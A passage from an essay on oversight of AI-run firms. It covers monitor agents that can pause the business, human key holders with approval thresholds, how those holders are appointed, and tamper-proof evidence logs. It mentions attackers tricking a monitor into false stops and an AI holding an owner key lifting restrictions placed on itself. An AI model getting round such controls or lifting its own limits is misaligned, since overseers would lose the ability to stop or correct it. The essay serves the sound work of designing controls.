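Patel's argument supports letting an AI system make that first stop, since only another AI could follow the firm's activity. Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports leaving it to people who don't depend on the firm's success. An institution can combine the two approaches by letting a monitoring agent, built on a different model from the managers, impose a pause of about an hour. People would hold the keys to extend the pause, restart the business, move its money or change its limits. Attackers might trick the monitor into stopping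 the firm repeatedly. A gift shop could tolerate these stops, but a lending protocol could not during a market crash, so its monitor would need to block only new loans and let liquidations continue.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes nearly the reverse. In its "A-corp", a company for AI entities, one or more AIs receive "owner" permissions and a private key, and delegate narrower powers to others. For example, an agent might be allowed to research a service but not to pay for it. The delegation is sensible, but an AI that holds the owner's key can lift any restriction it has imposed.

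The number of human key holders who must approve an action should depend on what the action does. Suppose that seven people hold keys and each can respond within an hour 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least three will be available in 99.5 percent of emergencies, but at least five in only 85 percent. Three signatures could be enough to extend a pause for a few days, while five could be required to restart the business or move money. Three dishonest holders could still halt the firm for those few days, but that is less serious than letting them empty its accounts. The holders should also work for different employers, because seven people with the same boss provide little more protection than one person.

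A pause must also cover everything the agent can use. After the theft from Balancer in 2025, the blockchain company Sonic Labs froze suspected accounts within two hours, but the attacker still got 78.5 percent of the money out, having signed permissions that let another account move it. Similarly, stopping one AI agent would achieve little if its copies kept their passwords and bank cards.

Deciding whom the key holders should answer to is harder. Owners have the clearest claim because the money is theirs, but they lose income during a pause, while the harm may fall on strangers. Election by token holders has the same weakness, and a few large delegates often decide the outcome. If regulators adopted List's rule, an insurer would have to pay for harm to outsiders, so it would have a reason to want the agents stopped. Owners could appoint four of the seven key holders and the insurer three.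 Either side could then extend a pause, but neither could restart the business alone. The insurer might pause too readily, but the extension would expire after a few days.

Whoever appoints them, the key holders need evidence that was not written by the agents. List supports an "ethical black box", a recorder like those in aircraft, proposed by the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Elem and Talmon recommend publishing the criteria for intervention before any incident, which would give outsiders a standard for judging the key holders. Holders who met those criteria should not have to pay personally for an honest mistake, or they may be afraid to act.

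Emergency powers can outlive the emergency, and Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, renewed repeatedly since 1948. They recommend that councils regularly seek a new mandate, and that a power to pause expire only after a protocol has passed specific security tests. The power to pause some of Balancer's pools had expired on a fixed date, so nobody could pause them during the 2025 theft. An AI-run institution has less reason than a protocol to give up its keys, because a contract that nobody changes can build up a track record, while a firm that replaces its model every few months has to start a new one each time.
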